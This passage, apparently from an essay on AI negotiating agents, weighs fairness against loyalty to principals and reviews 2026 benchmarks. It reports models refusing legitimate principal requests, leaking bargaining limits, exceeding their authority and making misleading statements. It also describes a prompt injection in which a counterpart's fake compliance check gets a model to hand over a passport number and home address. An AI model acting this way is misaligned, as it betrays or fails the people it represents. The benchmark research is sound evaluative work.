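The third premise matters most for keeping secrets. A representative has to keep its principal's limit private, but an agent rewarded on the sum has no reason to, because the price doesn't affect its reward. Liao and colleagues' sum-trained models often sent each other their exact point values. This is harmless between two such agents, but not when the counterpart exploits it. In Liu's test of that case, a simple negotiating program captured 70 per cent of the surplus on average, and none of it after Liu added one sentence stating its limit. This is a worst case, because Liu programmed the counterpart to offer exactly the stated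 limit and then refuse to move.

### What people tell their agents to do

One reply to the objection is that principals may want a fair deal. In *Social decisions and fairness change*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) compared how people bargain for themselves and how they instruct a program to bargain for them. In the first experiment, 197 people each decided how many of 20 lottery tickets to offer a stranger. They played the ultimatum game and a variant, the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their own share even if the other side refuses. Averaged over both games, people offered 7.22 tickets through a program and 6.39 directly.

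In the second experiment, 198 people received offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those who responded directly accepted 62 per cent of the time, but those who wrote instructions for an agent told it to accept 39 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, people negotiated over several issues with a counterpart that kept making unfair offers. They were less likely to concede or reach an agreement when they acted through an agent.

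De Melo and colleagues think people who instruct an agent rely on general rules such as fairness because the instruction has to cover every offer that might arrive. People who decided in advance without an agent showed the same concern for fairness, which supports this explanation.

However, these principals' instructions look more like inequity aversion than joint welfare, because they combine better offers to others with less tolerance of bad offers. An agent that maximised joint welfare in the ultimatum game would accept 2 tickets out of 20, because refusing destroys all 20. Offers also rose by less than one ticket, and people still kept well over half.

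Experience can change what principals want. In *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), Mell, Lucas and Gratch asked people how likely they would be to authorise an agent to use each of 17 tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The participants then spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with a programmed negotiator and answered the questions again. Their average willingness to authorise misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after they faced a tough negotiator, but did not rise after they faced a fair one. The tough negotiators never lied, so people were not simply copying them. People were more comfortable with withholding information than with misrepresentation, and rated it 5.19 before negotiating and 4.91 afterwards.

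Principals who can choose between agents may also avoid generous ones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which principals chose another person to decide how much to give away. They tended to pick whoever would give the least. So principals want different things in different situations, which is a better argument for letting them set the agent's fairness than for fixing it.

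### Agents whose preferences the other side can see

A principal who cares only about money can still gain from an agent that cares about something else. Suppose the buyer has to spend 20 on inspecting the good before the seller's agent names a final price. If the buyer knows the agent is selfish, the buyer expects a price of 200 and stays home, so the seller earns nothing. If the buyer knows the agent will charge 150, the trip is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to the buyer, who therefore comes, and the seller gains 50.

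Economists call this strategic delegation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which principals first sign contracts with agents, who then play for them. They proved that if everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game, even a lopsided one, can become the only equilibrium. For example, a buyer whose agent is known to refuse less than 45 of the 100 will get a better final offer than a buyer with a selfish agent, so a principal can gain from having an agent known to be stubborn as well as from having one known to be fair.

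Both strategies fail if the other side can't see the agent's preferences. Once the buyer has paid for the inspection, the seller would earn 100 by secretly switching to a selfish agent, instead of 50 with a fair one. The buyer expects this and stays at home. Similarly, if the seller can't tell whether the buyer has sent a stubborn agent, the final offer will be the same either way, so the buyer does best with an agent that accepts any gain. A seller who understands this will ask for nearly 200. Hidden delegation can still have some effect in certain games, but most of the advantage disappears.

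A company could advertise a fair AI agent and then privately instruct it to get the highest price, so counterparts can't learn the agent's preferences from an announcement alone. They would need to inspect the agent, trust a platform that had inspected it, or rely on the agent's record.

How a machine behaves affects whether people cooperate with it. In each of ten rounds in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants exchanged messages with a new partner and then chose whether to cooperate. Even when they knew their partner was a machine, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. A principal may therefore gain from an agent known to be fair, but not from one known to be unconditionally generous.

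Principals can also receive lower offers when an agent represents them. In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, people offered 7.27 tickets to a person but only 6.34 to an agent representing a person.

### Limits on conduct

A developer can instead leave the objective unchanged and restrict how the agent pursues it. The agent bargains only for its principal, but it may not lie or make threats.

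Lawyers work under a similar arrangement. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the rule's official comment, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. By that convention, the trained buyer's statement "I can go no higher", made with $26 of its budget unspent, may have been acceptable. Developers have to decide whether to hold agents to a stricter standard.

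*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a version of this middle position. Its agents are allowed to withhold information that would weaken the principal's position, but truthfulness, legal duties and safety come first. The paper excludes cases where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application.

A penalty for lying is weaker than a limit. Suppose a lie raises the agent's payoff by 30, and the training program catches half of all lies. A penalty of 40 for each lie caught reduces its payoff by only 20 on average, so training still favours lying. The penalty would have to exceed 60 to discourage the lie, and a developer rarely knows in advance how much the agent will gain from lying.

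Ordinary code can block a forbidden move, however profitable, but only if it can recognise the move. When Liu added such a guard to one model, it prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. The guard did nothing to stop the model from giving away secrets, because it did not read the messages.

Recognising a misleading statement takes judgement. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out its thinking on how the model should behave, it said that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore reserves what it calls hard constraints for some especially high-stakes behaviours.

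It may also be difficult to train a tough negotiator without making it less honest. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, point to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Dropping it made Opus 4.8 more honest, but also easier to scam and "less able to negotiate good deals".

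Huang and colleagues had a better result. They checked 500 replies from each of their models before and after loyalty training. At most 3.1 per cent contained false or misleading statements, and training changed the rate little. But their reward scored individual replies for progress and secrecy, not for the final price, so lying may have done less to raise it.

Honesty and a ban on threats don't protect a counterpart that misjudges its own interests. In the rice-haggling experiment, the profit-trained seller's average price was slightly above what the buyer should have been willing to pay. An honest seller could still take advantage of such a buyer. A developer could also forbid the agent to close a deal that it knows would leave the other side worse off.

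### How the 2026 benchmarks measure loyalty

Liu turned the duties of a human agent into a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It has 1,764 scenarios in which a model acts for a principal in situations such as a refund dispute, a private sale or a negotiation over a hospital bill. The principal sets a limit and a range of terms for which the agent must ask permission. A fixed program plays the counterpart, so every model faces the same opponent.

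A model achieves "faithful success" if it gets a deal within the principal's limits, or no deal if none is possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing protected information. Liu measured the surplus separately, on a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best result that a faithful agent could get. The table shows the careful program and four of the 17 open models that Liu tested:

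| Agent | Faithful success | Agreements | Average surplus | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92% | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 0.32 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 0.16 | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 0.12 | 18% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | −0.01 | 80% |

Across all 17 models, 48 per cent of agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Most models revealed the principal's limit far more often than they agreed to terms worse than that limit. In one case, an internet provider offered a $140 credit to a customer who would accept no less than $145. The customer's agent asked for $165, but said the customer would file a complaint unless they reached an agreement "at or above $145". They settled at $145.

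Counterparts could also plant instructions in their messages. One message claimed that a compliance check required the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Such instructions worked in 5 to 57 per cent of the cases where Liu tried them, depending on the model.

An agent can respect most of its duties and still be a weak advocate. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model in the table, closed as many deals as the careful program but won less than half as much surplus. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and ran the open models with little or no reasoning, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

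Li and Shi tested 13 models, including commercial ones, on a benchmark called PrincipalBench. It covers six kinds of failure:

- revealing a secret
- giving in under pressure
- hinting that the principal is in a hurry
- putting a secret into a written document, such as an advertisement
- exposing information about third parties
- refusing legitimate requests, such as when the principal wants a summary of their own notes

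Nine models failed in fewer than 20 per cent of tests. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54, 71 and 75 per cent, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, which makes an agent of little use to its principal even if it tells the counterpart nothing. Instructions to treat the counterpart as an untrustworthy stranger did not help these three models.

Li and Shi argue that leaking and refusing involve a basic trade-off, because none of their methods produced a model that rarely did either. But Huang and colleagues later trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reduced refusals on PrincipalBench from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent and leaks from 12.0 to 10.2 per cent. The trade-off may therefore be less rigid than Li and Shi suggest.

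In their own benchmark, Huang and colleagues treat loyalty as control over information. An agent should not reveal facts that the other side can exploit, and manipulated evidence should not change its decisions. To measure leaks, they give the agent's reply to a second model, which has not seen the principal's private information and tries to infer it from the reply. The leakage score is the share of private facts this model recovers, weighted by importance. The training reward for this part is a task-progress score minus half the leakage score.

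Training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's leakage from 37 to 6 per cent and raised its task score from 58 to 63 per cent. Without this training, leakage was 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints.

None of these studies tested agents trained on joint welfare, inequity aversion or the Nash product, so they cannot show whether such training makes an agent less loyal to its principal. A developer could test this by running all three benchmarks on such an agent.

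### Concessions without fairness training

A principal can lose an advocate even if the agent isn't trained to be fair. In the 2025 chip-trading experiment, Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often proposed trades that gained them little or left them worse off. The models sometimes offered as many as five chips for each one they requested, whereas people tended to offer about one for one. The models also gave away chips early that they could have used in better trades later. Having them draft several proposals and choose the best did not improve their results much.

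Qian and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from training on cooperative conversations, which implicitly rewards avoiding friction. Li and Shi give a similar explanation, that chat models learn to defer to whoever is speaking to them, which in a negotiation is the counterpart.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old, but Liu's results suggest that newer open models are also weak advocates. Of the 17 models, 15 captured a fifth of the available surplus or less. Some of that shortfall came from failed negotiations and from models revealing their bargaining limits, so generosity doesn't explain all of it.

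Given these defaults, a model without fairness training may give way by habit, rather than being the determined advocate that the objection is based on. An agent that reliably held out for an even split would serve the principal better than such a model. Training on the principal's own payoff might serve them better still, though with some loss of honesty.

### Consent and unequal parties

Agency law generally allows one human agent to act for both sides if both give informed consent. A developer could apply the same principle by telling principals how much weight an agent gives to the other side, since calling it "fair" would not tell them enough. For the seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit, giving the buyer's gain half weight reduced average profit by about a tenth, and giving it full weight eliminated the profit. Many sellers might agree to half weight but not to full weight.

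Principals need this information in advance because they may not notice a poor result. Liu cites Anthropic's trials with its employees, in which better models got better prices but users did not notice the difference. A principal may also want to change the settings from deal to deal, for example to make the agent generous when selling a bicycle to a neighbour and tougher when dealing with an insurer.

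Consent is less meaningful when one side has few choices. Suppose a tenant relies on a free assistant that counts both sides' dollars equally, while the landlord is a large company whose agent maximises profit. The assistant has no reason to resist a $50 rent increase, because the company gains what the tenant loses. The tenant is also less able to absorb a loss than a company that can spread its losses over thousands of leases.

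Large organisations can also wear people down. Liu's scenarios include institutions that call an offer final and falsely claim there is nobody to appeal to. The models appealed in only 56 per cent of these cases. Huang and colleagues warn that disloyal agents do the most harm to people with less power, or less expertise to notice the problem.

A poor principal may still have a selfish reason to prefer a fair agent, because a failed negotiation can hurt them more. In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, selfish agents scored almost as well as fair ones despite failing to reach a deal far more often. If each failure also took 10 points from the principal, for example because a tenant lost their home, the selfish agents' average would fall to 3.8 and the fair agents' to 5.4. But a company that knew how badly the tenant needed the flat could use this against either agent.

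If the company's agent is the one that aims for an even split, and the tenant's agent represents only the tenant, any concession goes to the poorer side, and the company has chosen to make it. Developers who want fairer outcomes could therefore start with the agents that large firms use, and leave consumers' agents as advocates that are forbidden to lie or threaten. Firms have little reason to agree to this unless the law requires it, or customers can verify that an agent is fair and prefer firms that use one.
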